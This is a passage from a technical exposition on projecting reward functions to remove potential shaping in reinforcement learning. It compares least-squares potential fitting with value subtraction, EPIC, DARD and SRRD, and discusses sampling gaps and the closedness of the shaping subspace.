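For a self-loop, the four changes to L fall on the same entry and add up to (1 − γ)²w. A terminal state whose potential is fixed at zero has no row or column in L.

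Steps 2 and 4 take time proportional to the number of transitions, so most of the computation is in step 3. On the 10 by 10 grid, L has 10,000 entries, of which 460 are nonzero. A solver that treats the zeros like any other entry needs about 330,000 multiplications. L doesn't depend on the reward, so the same factorization can be reused for every reward in a comparison, and each further reward takes about 10,000 multiplications. With a million states, the same solver would need 8 terabytes just to store L. An iterative solver such as conjugate gradients uses only the nonzero entries. If every state has a self-loop with about as much weight as its other transitions, the number of iterations grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

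A reward can be projected without computing the projection matrix P, which Karwowski and colleagues say takes too much computation in environments with many states. The four steps do this on the grid without constructing P, which has 211,600 entries there.

### Fitting a potential to sampled transitions

If the states are too many to list, we can draw transitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and fit a function U on states that minimizes the average of

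(R(s,a,s') + γU(s') − U(s))².

This average estimates the squared length of R + GU divided by the total weight. Its minimizer is U = −Φ, where Φ solves the normal equations. At this U, the expression in brackets is the canonical reward. For the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) with equal weights, the minimizer is U = (0.8, 0.2).

If U is an estimate of the value function, the expression in brackets, R + γU(s') − U(s), is its temporal-difference error, or how much better a step turned out than estimated. The orthogonal projection therefore minimizes the mean squared temporal-difference error. Value subtraction instead uses the solution of the Bellman equation, for which the errors on steps out of each state average to zero. Under the random policy, that solution is V = (0.75, 0.25).

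People estimating values usually avoid the squared temporal-difference error because of the double-sampling problem. They want to minimize the squared Bellman error, which averages the error over steps from each state before squaring it. Squaring a single sampled error overestimates this on average, by the variance of the error. An unbiased estimate needs two independent steps from the same state, which a simulator can supply but a recorded trajectory usually can't.

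In the example, V has a squared Bellman error of zero and an error variance of 0.0781. The minimizer (0.8, 0.2) has a squared Bellman error of 0.0025 and a variance of 0.0725, for a lower total of 0.075. The minimizer is the correct answer for the projection, because the squared length of a reward is the sum of the squares of its individual entries, and one sampled transition gives an unbiased estimate of that sum. It would be biased only as an estimate of V.

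In code, the two methods can differ by a single line. Gradient descent on the full loss adjusts both U(s) and U(s'), and at the minimum of this loss the errors satisfy the balance condition. Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats γU(s') as a fixed target and adjusts only U(s), so when it converges, the weighted errors out of each state sum to zero. The result is value subtraction for the policy that the weights define. This solution doesn't depend on how the weight is spread across states. Doubling both weights out of x leaves it at (0.75, 0.25) but moves the minimizer of the full loss from (0.8, 0.2) to about (0.78, 0.10).

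### Averaging over next states, and a scheme with two potentials

The double-sampling problem returns if the projection should also remove S'-redistribution. Suppose an action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on where it leads. Its expected reward is 0, but the square of any one outcome is 1. The three losses differ only in what they average before squaring:

| Average before squaring | What the minimizer gives | Minimizer in the example | Independent steps needed per sample |
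|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Orthogonal projection that removes shaping | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 |
| Next states | Orthogonal projection that removes shaping and S'-redistribution | (0.8, 0.2), since every outcome is certain | 2 |
| Actions and next states | Value subtraction | (0.75, 0.25) | 2 |

Karwowski and colleagues need the second of these projections, since their rewards have one entry per state and action. For large environments, they designed but did not implement a method that trains two potentials. The first, φ, shapes the expected reward, averaged over next states. The second, φ̃, produces a pure shaping term, averaged the same way. Training adjusts φ to increase the dot product of the two resulting vectors and φ̃ to decrease it. They state that φ converges to the potential that makes the shaped reward orthogonal to every shaping term.

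The scheme has the correct fixed point, because the gradient with respect to φ̃ is zero only if the shaped reward is orthogonal to all shaping terms, and the gradient with respect to φ is zero only if the second vector is zero. But plain gradient steps don't converge to it. Let e be the difference between φ and the correct potential, and let L be the matrix of the normal equations for expected rewards. With very small steps, e changes at the rate Lφ̃ and φ̃ at the rate −Le. Since L is symmetric, ‖e‖² + ‖φ̃‖² stays constant, so the two potentials circle the solution forever. Larger steps make them spiral outward. In the running example, a step size of 0.1 increases the error in one direction by about 3 per cent per step.

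Adding half the squared length of φ̃'s shaping term to the quantity that φ̃ minimizes damps the rotation, so the scheme converges for small enough steps. The scheme still needs two independent next states, because both vectors contain an average over next states. Replacing φ̃ with a free function h(s,a) avoids this. If δ is the temporal-difference error, the average of 2hδ − h² for a given state and action is largest when h equals the average of δ, and this maximum is the square of that average. Each sample of 2hδ − h² uses only one next state.

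### Neural potentials

In large environments U is usually a neural network, which can represent some potentials better than others. Shaping a reward with Ψ changes the exact minimizer from U to U − Ψ. If the network can't represent U − Ψ well, the projection gives different outputs for the original reward and its shaped version. Both outputs are still in the original reward's potential-shaping class, as long as the code adds exactly γU(s') − U(s).

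The loss helps to monitor this error. If U* is the exact minimizer, Pythagoras gives

‖R + GU‖² = ‖PR‖² + ‖G(U − U*)‖².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on U, so every reduction in the true loss brings the output closer to the representative. A direct check is to add a known shaping term to the reward, fit U again and see whether the output changes.

Jenner and Gleave trained potentials by gradient descent in this way, but with objectives meant to make rewards easier to read. Their method needs only the reward's values on sampled transitions, so the reward model can be a black box. They used a table of potentials for the grid world, and small networks or sometimes a linear function for mountain car, a standard control task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One kind of objective favours sparse rewards by minimizing the average of f(r), where r is the shaped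 reward. The other kind favours smooth rewards by minimizing the average of f applied to the difference between two consecutive rewards. The function f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|), which gives four objectives.

None of the four defines a projection. With |x|, the sparsity objective can have many minimizers, such as the triangle of rewards in the class of (0, 1, 0, 0), and the result depends on where training starts. The reference-action rule with moving as the reference is linear and happens to reach the minimum in every class of the two-state example, but any other minimizers have the same objective value.

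The selection rule that minimizes the sparsity objective with log(1 + |x|) is not linear. It selects (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) from their own classes, so if it were linear, it would select their sum, (0, 1, 0, 1), from the sum's class. But the objective is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, at (0, 1, 0, 1) and only about 1.32 at (−1/2, 0, 0, 3/2), which is in the same class.

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the smoothness objectives. Since constant rewards are shaping terms for γ below 1, these objectives can't single out one member of a class. Choosing f(x) = x² would turn the sparsity objective into the loss for the orthogonal projection. With the same f, minimizing the smoothness objective would mean solving linear equations, but a further rule would have to fix the constant.

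On mountain car, preprocessing simplified rewards learned from simulated preferences, but the results were still noisy. It helped most when the preferences came from a reward shaped with the optimal value function. The sparsity objective did better there than the smoothness objective. Preprocessing made shaped versions of the true reward simple and free of noise, so Jenner and Gleave attribute the remaining noise to real errors in the learned rewards.

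Approximation errors matter more when the shaping is large. Skalse and colleagues tested sampled distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, and got a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent rewards whose true distance is 0. Small relative errors can produce a gap this large. In the two-state example, shaping (0, 1, 0, 0) with a potential of 100 at y and 0 at x gives (0, 51, −50, −100). The value of y under the random policy is then −99.75. If an estimate is off by 1 per cent and gives −98.75, value subtraction returns (−0.375, 0.875, −0.625, −0.875) instead of (−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125). After rescaling to length 1, the two are 0.95 apart. A least-squares potential with the same error would cause the same problem.

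### Missing transitions

A sample may also lack some transitions. If U is a table with a free value for every state, the fit is still an exact orthogonal projection, with each transition weighted by how often it occurs in the sample. Two equivalent rewards therefore get identical outputs on the same sample, however small it is.

Fitting the potential to samples can remove too much of the reward. If a single trajectory never visits a state twice, we can give its first state any value, choose the value of the second state to make the first error zero, choose the value of the third to make the second error zero, and so on. Every reward then gets the representative zero. In a continuous space, trajectories almost never return to the same state, so an unrestricted potential could reduce any reward to zero on the sampled transitions. Only the limits on what a network can fit prevent this, which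 is a reason to measure the loss on transitions that weren't used in training.

Smaller gaps in the sample remove only part of the information. If the sample in the two-state example never contains the move from y to x, the fit gives the same output as for the one-way door, (−1/3, 1/6, 1/6). Settling in y still beats staying in x by 1, but two reward functions that differ only in the reward for moving from y to x now get the same output.

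EPIC's sampled version leaves some of the shaping in place when rewards are missing from its batch. It estimates the average reward out of s by summing rewards over a batch of actions and next states and dividing by the batch size. Each of those rewards should contain −Φ(s), so that subtracting the average cancels the −Φ(s) in the original reward. If only a fraction f of the rewards are available but the sum is still divided by the full batch size, the average contains −fΦ(s), and −(1 − f)Φ(s) remains after the subtraction.

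Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect of missing transitions in an environment with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. Each reward was 1 plus the shaping term of a random potential with values between −20 and 20, so the correct canonical value was always 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's estimate for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about 33 per cent of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77 per cent missing. DARD's estimates varied less. The least-squares fit would return 0 in all three cases, because each reward is itself a shaping term and remains one on any subset of the transitions.

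Their own method, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), replaces EPIC's averages over all states with averages over successors. Let S₁ be a random successor of s' and S₅ a successor of S₁. Let S₂ be a random successor of s and S₆ a successor of S₂. Let S₃ be a random state from which a sampled transition starts, and S₄ a successor of S₃. With a random action A, the canonical reward is

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

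All shaping cancels. Only the last two terms pair states that may not be connected, but the sample is still likely to contain some of those pairs because S₃ can equal S₂ and S₄ can equal S₁.

SRRD is not a projection in general. To see this, define

f(s) = E[R(s,A,S₂) + γR(S₂,A,S₆) − γR(S₃,A,S₆)].

Leaving aside a special rule for terminal states, the output equals R + γf(s') − f(s), plus a constant, plus

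γ²E[R(S₃,A,S₅) − R(S₄,A,S₅)].

For γ below 1, the constant and the terms in f are shaping terms. The last expression varies with s' and is generally not a shaping term. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, this expression is zero, and SRRD is then a projection that removes exactly the shaping subspace.

For an example where they differ, let the agent stay with probability 3/4 and let S₃ be x with probability 3/4. SRRD then turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into about (−0.184, 0.621, 0.027, 0.223). The output's class has coordinates a = 1.016 and b = −0.016, compared with 1 and 0 for the original. With the same action probabilities, DARD's output has coordinates 0.8125 and 0.0625, which are much further from the original. In a sample of long trajectories, S₃ and S₄ differ only through the first and last state of each trajectory, so SRRD stays close to the original class. The mismatch is larger in a sample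 of many short episodes.

Nyanhongo and colleagues compared SRRD with EPIC and DARD in the seven domains of their agent-identification test. They report that rewards from the same agent were more similar under SRRD than under EPIC or DARD, and rewards from different agents were more different. The advantage also held when they used unbiased estimates of the averages and when they used regression to fill in missing rewards.

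To canonicalize a batch of 1,000 transitions using 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC processes on the order of a million reward terms, while SRRD and DARD process on the order of a billion. One pass of the least-squares fit over the same transitions uses 1,000 rewards, but the fit needs many passes.

### When the best potential doesn't exist

With infinitely many states, even unlimited data may not be enough to compute the projection, because the limit of a sequence of shaping terms need not be a shaping term. An example is the line of integers where only the first step to the right earns 1 and the weights fall like γ²ⁿ with distance n from 0. The potential γ⁻ⁿ reproduces this reward, but its weighted squares are all 1, so it has infinite length. Multiplying it by a factor that falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 over N states gives a potential of finite length, and subtracting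 that potential's shaping term leaves a reward of squared length 1/N. Shaping can thus make the reward as short as we like but never zero, so the class has no shortest member. A training run would lower the loss forever while the potential grew without limit.

Under the weight conditions given earlier, Jenner and colleagues prove that the shaping subspace is closed, meaning that it contains all such limits, so every class has a shortest member. The line of integers violates the condition that the transitions inside any set of states carry at least α times the set's weight, because no step starts and ends in the same state and a set of one state therefore has no transitions inside it.

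Their proof sorts states into bands within which |Φ| is nearly constant. For a transition inside a band, γΦ(s') is too small to cancel Φ(s), so the shaping term keeps a definite share of the potential's length. Making the bands ever narrower gives

‖GΦ‖ ≥ √α(1 − γ)‖Φ‖,

which is slightly stronger than their own bound with 1 − √γ. If a sequence of shaping terms converges, this inequality forces the potentials to converge too, and the limit is the shaping term of their limit.

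The inequality also bounds the error of a fitted potential U. If the squared length of the output exceeds its minimum by ε², then U is within ε/(√α(1 − γ)) of the exact minimizer. For α = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε.

The condition is hard to meet in continuous spaces. It fails for any agent that moves at least some minimum distance at every step, because no transition then starts and ends inside a small enough region. Jenner and colleagues expect weaker conditions to suffice. Restricting the potential to weighted sums of finitely many fixed features avoids the problem, because the shaping terms then form a finite-dimensional subspace, which is always closed. But the fit then removes only the shaping that those features can express.
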